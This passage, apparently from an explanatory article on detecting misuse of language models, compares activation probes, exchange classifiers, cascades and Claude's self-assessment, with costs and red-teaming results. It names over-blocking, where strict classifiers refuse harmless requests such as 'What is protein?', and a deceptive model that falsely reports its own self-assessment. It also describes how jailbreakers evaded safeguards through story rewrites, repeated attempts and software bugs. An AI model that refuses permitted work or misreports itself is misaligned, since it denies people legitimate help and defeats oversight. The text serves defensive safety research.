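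A small risk of a false alarm in each passage adds up over a very long prompt. Suppose a harmless passage of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of pushing the moving average over the threshold. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 900 such passages, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 9%. A stricter threshold, set by putting less weight on missed attacks, helped somewhat, but the EMA probe still flagged 4.19% of long harmless prompts and 67.21% of the security conversations.

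The EMA probe's overall error was even higher than the mean probe's, but this depends on DeepMind's weighting, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. More false alarms could be acceptable if the EMA probe were the first stage of a cascade, but escalating 13.55% of long prompts would exceed a 5% budget on the prompts that take the most compute to check.

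DeepMind's remedy was a better way of combining tokens. In the selected probe, a small neural network first transforms each token's activations. Ten "attention heads" then each give every token j a value v_j and a positive weight α_j, both of which the probe learns to compute from the activations. For each window of ten consecutive tokens ending at position t, a head calculates the weighted average

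v̄_t = (Σ α_j v_j) / (Σ α_j), with both sums over j = t − 9 to t.

The final score comes from the highest window averages, so a short harmful passage can still stand out in a very long prompt. The learned weights let the probe discount tokens that carry little evidence.

This probe missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts when the prompts were long, although it was trained on short ones. A similar attention probe without the windows missed 87.88% of long attacks. Training that probe on long prompts cut its miss rate to 1.34%, with 1.17% of long harmless prompts flagged. However, this training was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for such long prompts do not fit in the processors' memory.

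The selected probe also missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The paper calls the rewritten prompts adaptive red teaming, but Gemini wrote each one in a single attempt without feedback from the probe. An attacker who could keep trying would presumably do better, and the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

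DeepMind also built a cascade that works much as Cunningham and colleagues had suggested. The probe's score settles a case when it is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, Flash handled 8% of prompts according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. The saving is large either way, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

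## Using probes on live traffic

In January 2026, about seven months after the study on stored prompts, Cunningham and colleagues described a detector that uses a probe to screen every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads both the prompt and the answer, and scores the answer as the model writes it.

### Judging the prompt and answer together

The first Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and answers separately, but a harmful answer can look harmless without its prompt. The new system therefore uses exchange classifiers, which first check the prompt alone, then check the growing answer together with the prompt every few tokens. This needed no special training because the researchers' standard input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

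To compare the designs, the researchers built their own version of the first system and paid people to attack both. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would work on eight questions about weapons. The researchers graded the answers by the same standard of detail as in the first bug bounty, and counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it met that standard on more than five questions. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

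The rate per attempt fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, and chance would give two or fewer about 21% of the time. Part of the argument for exchange classifiers is therefore that they have more information. They also use 50% more compute than the old design, because a larger model reads the answers.

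To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade in which a small classifier screened traffic and escalated roughly 10% of it to a classifier about three times larger. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though an updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold saving. The first stage made up about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all traffic. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of the first stage's compute.

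### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

For each token, the system joins the activations from every layer of the policy model into one long vector, which the probe turns into a logit. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, using all layers gave the best results, and probes on fewer layers consistently missed more attacks.

A single odd token could still produce a very high logit and stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

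z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 20, the average is −2.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of only 0.08. Sixteen consecutive tokens with a logit of 3 would give a score of 0.95. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best. On live traffic, the system uses an exponential moving average instead because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

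A harder problem is that each training exchange has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score at every point in the answer. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless discussion of chemistry, after which conversation A turns to making a weapon and conversation B stays harmless. The model's activations during the shared opening are identical, so the probe must give both openings the same score. If every token counts equally in training, the label for A pushes that score up and the label for B pushes it down, so the probe learns to give the harmless opening a score of 0.5.

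Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position t a weight that depends on the probe's own smoothed logit:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), with the sum over all positions s in the exchange.

The loss for the exchange is the sum of w_t times the ordinary logistic loss at each position. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor high logits, and the researchers set it to 1.

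Suppose, for illustration, that the opening makes up half of each conversation and has a smoothed logit of −4, while the harmful half of A has a logit of 3. With equal weights, A's loss is about 2.03, almost all of it from the opening, where the probe's low score disagrees with the label "harmful". With the new weights, the opening gets less than 0.1% of the total weight and the loss drops to 0.05. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

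Suppose the probe also gives the second half of B a logit of 3, which would be a false alarm. The loss would be 1.53 with equal weights and about 3.05 with the new weights. The higher loss matches how the system works on live traffic, where one high score is enough to stop the rest of an answer. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of missed attacks, and using both did better than either alone.

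The probe needed only about a quarter of the training exchanges, and more data did not improve it. For labels, the researchers used scores from a classifier they had trained from Claude Sonnet 4, but the harmful-or-harmless labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. Recomputing the activations during training was much faster than saving and loading them, because activations from every layer take up so much space. Each probe is small enough that a developer can train several versions at once on the same activations.

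### How the probe compared with separate classifiers

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose work they had never used for training. They compared it with two standalone exchange classifiers, a small one that was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of that size. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

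About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It beat the extra-small classifier and nearly matched the small one while adding almost no computation. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the standalone classifiers. Equal false positive rates on WildChat can hide this difference, because few ordinary conversations are about laboratory science. A company whose customers include many biologists and chemists should set the probe's threshold using traffic like theirs.

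Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier worked much better than using either alone. Combining the two standalone classifiers helped far less. The probe and the small classifier differed more in how they ranked the exchanges than the two standalone classifiers did, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed. This may be because the probe uses the activations of a larger model, while both standalone classifiers started from smaller models.

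The researchers chose the weights for these averages on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The bias is probably small for the probe and the small classifier, since a plain average was already close to the best setting. A bigger limitation is that they cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show whether the new training would prevent the false alarms that Google DeepMind saw with an EMA probe on much longer prompts.

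### The production system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

For example, if the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a probe score that suggests misuse. The system also still uses the probe's score after escalation, whereas the 2025 cascade used only the second stage's score to make the decision.

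From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with the earlier designs and shows the compute each uses relative to the researchers' version of the first system.

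| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

#### Cost

Cunningham and colleagues report that the production system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade without a probe. This is consistent with a simple calculation. If the second-stage classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, a cascade whose first stage is a third of that size and escalates 10% of exchanges uses 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units. A cascade that starts with a probe that needs almost no compute and escalates 5.5% uses about 0.055 units, which is 7.9 times less.

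The paper also reports a larger, fortyfold reduction in compute, but this is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any design in the table. Compared with the first system, the reduction is about 29-fold, and some of it comes from newer classifiers and more efficient software. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is plausible because 3.5% of the first system's 23.7% overhead would be 0.8%.

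#### Refusals

Refusals probably fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That percentage compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first system's published figure of 0.38%. But the 0.38% was not statistically significant, and when the researchers rebuilt the first system and measured it again, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The later measurement is probably the better baseline, and the drop from it is about 32%.

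The cascade without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%. On ten million queries, that would mean about 3,600 refusals, compared with 5,000 for the production system and 7,300 for the rebuilt first system. The researchers took these measurements at different times, so small differences may reflect changes in the traffic. Adding the probe reduced the compute needed, but these figures don't show that it also reduced refusals.

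#### Red-teaming

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of any in the paper. Participants found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail.

A single vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the production system were as vulnerable as the rebuilt first system, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The result therefore suggests an improvement but doesn't establish it. There is almost no evidence of a difference between the production system and the cascade without a probe. At that cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and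 the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%.

Attempts from different rounds are also hard to compare. For the two later systems, the researchers raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the participants more effective, so the newer systems may be better than the raw rates suggest.

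Bug-bounty participants are not the strongest attackers either. They found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Automated attacks have since improved. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In October it announced that it had succeeded, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A developer who builds a probe today should expect attackers to use similar tools.

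Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. The red-teaming didn't test this directly, since participants attacked the probe and the classifier together. Mishra and colleagues found that some detectors largely follow the model's own decision to refuse, which is a reason for caution. The paper also reports that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks during development. Even a good detector can fail this way, so a developer has to test the whole system as users will reach it.

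### Probes and classifiers on later Claude models

Anthropic was using probes before the paper appeared. *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post online by September 2025, mentions classifiers and probes that run over every conversation with Claude Opus. The company later built probes for cyber misuse and used them with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

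Anthropic describes the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5 as "safety classifiers", AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous requests. It does not call them probes, so it is unclear whether they use the model's activations. They sort requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, lower-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as fixing known bugs. Security professionals do much of the high-risk work legitimately, but Anthropic planned to block this work until it could better ensure that only known good actors had access.

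Anthropic also deliberately set the threshold low. The classifiers therefore block some harmless and low-risk requests, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The model's filters could be strict in other fields too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its writer asked "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. This kind of error depends on how accurate the detector is and how many false alarms the developer will accept, so reducing the compute needed for detection does not prevent it.

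### Asking Claude for a verdict

In October 2026, Anthropic published a method that reuses the model's computation without a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

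The conversation is already in the key-value cache, so the model has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens. The extra computation is under 2% on real traffic, according to a Chinese news report on the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation.

The suffix probe of 2025 re-used the cache in the same way, but produced only one score for one kind of misuse. Self-assessment uses the model's ability to write, so one instruction can cover many kinds of harm and produce a category and a priority. The assessment runs after the answer, so it doesn't keep the user waiting, but the user may already have the harmful content.

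Self-assessment is closer to a baseline in the 2025 study, in which Anthropic appended a classification prompt to the policy model without training it on jailbreak data. The new method adds that training. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos Preview first read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format and for matching the correct flag, category, subcategory, refusal status and priority.

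This means changing the policy model, which Cunningham and colleagues avoided in 2025 because they feared side effects. In the imitation stage, Anthropic limited the risk by calculating the loss only on the assessment, so Claude did not learn to copy the users' harmful requests or the answers to them.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged, and 94% among high-priority cases. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. 凤凰网 likewise notes that Claude can inherit the blind spots of the model that taught it.

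Self-assessment covers a much wider range of misuse than weapons requests. If 1% of ten million conversations were potentially harmful, it would produce 78,000 correct flags and, at a 1% false positive rate, 99,000 false ones. That is a workable starting point for sorting cases by priority, though the same false positive rate would be far too high for blocking rare weapons requests.

凤凰网 reports that across four models, the share of misuse the method caught at a 1% false positive rate rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. Getting a probe to detect a new kind of misuse would normally require a developer to collect examples and train new weights.

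Self-assessment did poorly at blocking attacks in real time, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see when a system blocks them and keep changing the prompt until it works. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments for monitoring after the fact, which gives attackers no feedback. Each night, a system groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to the safety team.

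Zhang and colleagues say that since Anthropic began using self-assessment in June, the technique has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case reported by 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations from a single customer. Self-assessment is less suited to catching misconduct by the model itself, because a model that deceives users could also give a false assessment. A probe might still detect such a case because it does not rely on the model's written assessment.
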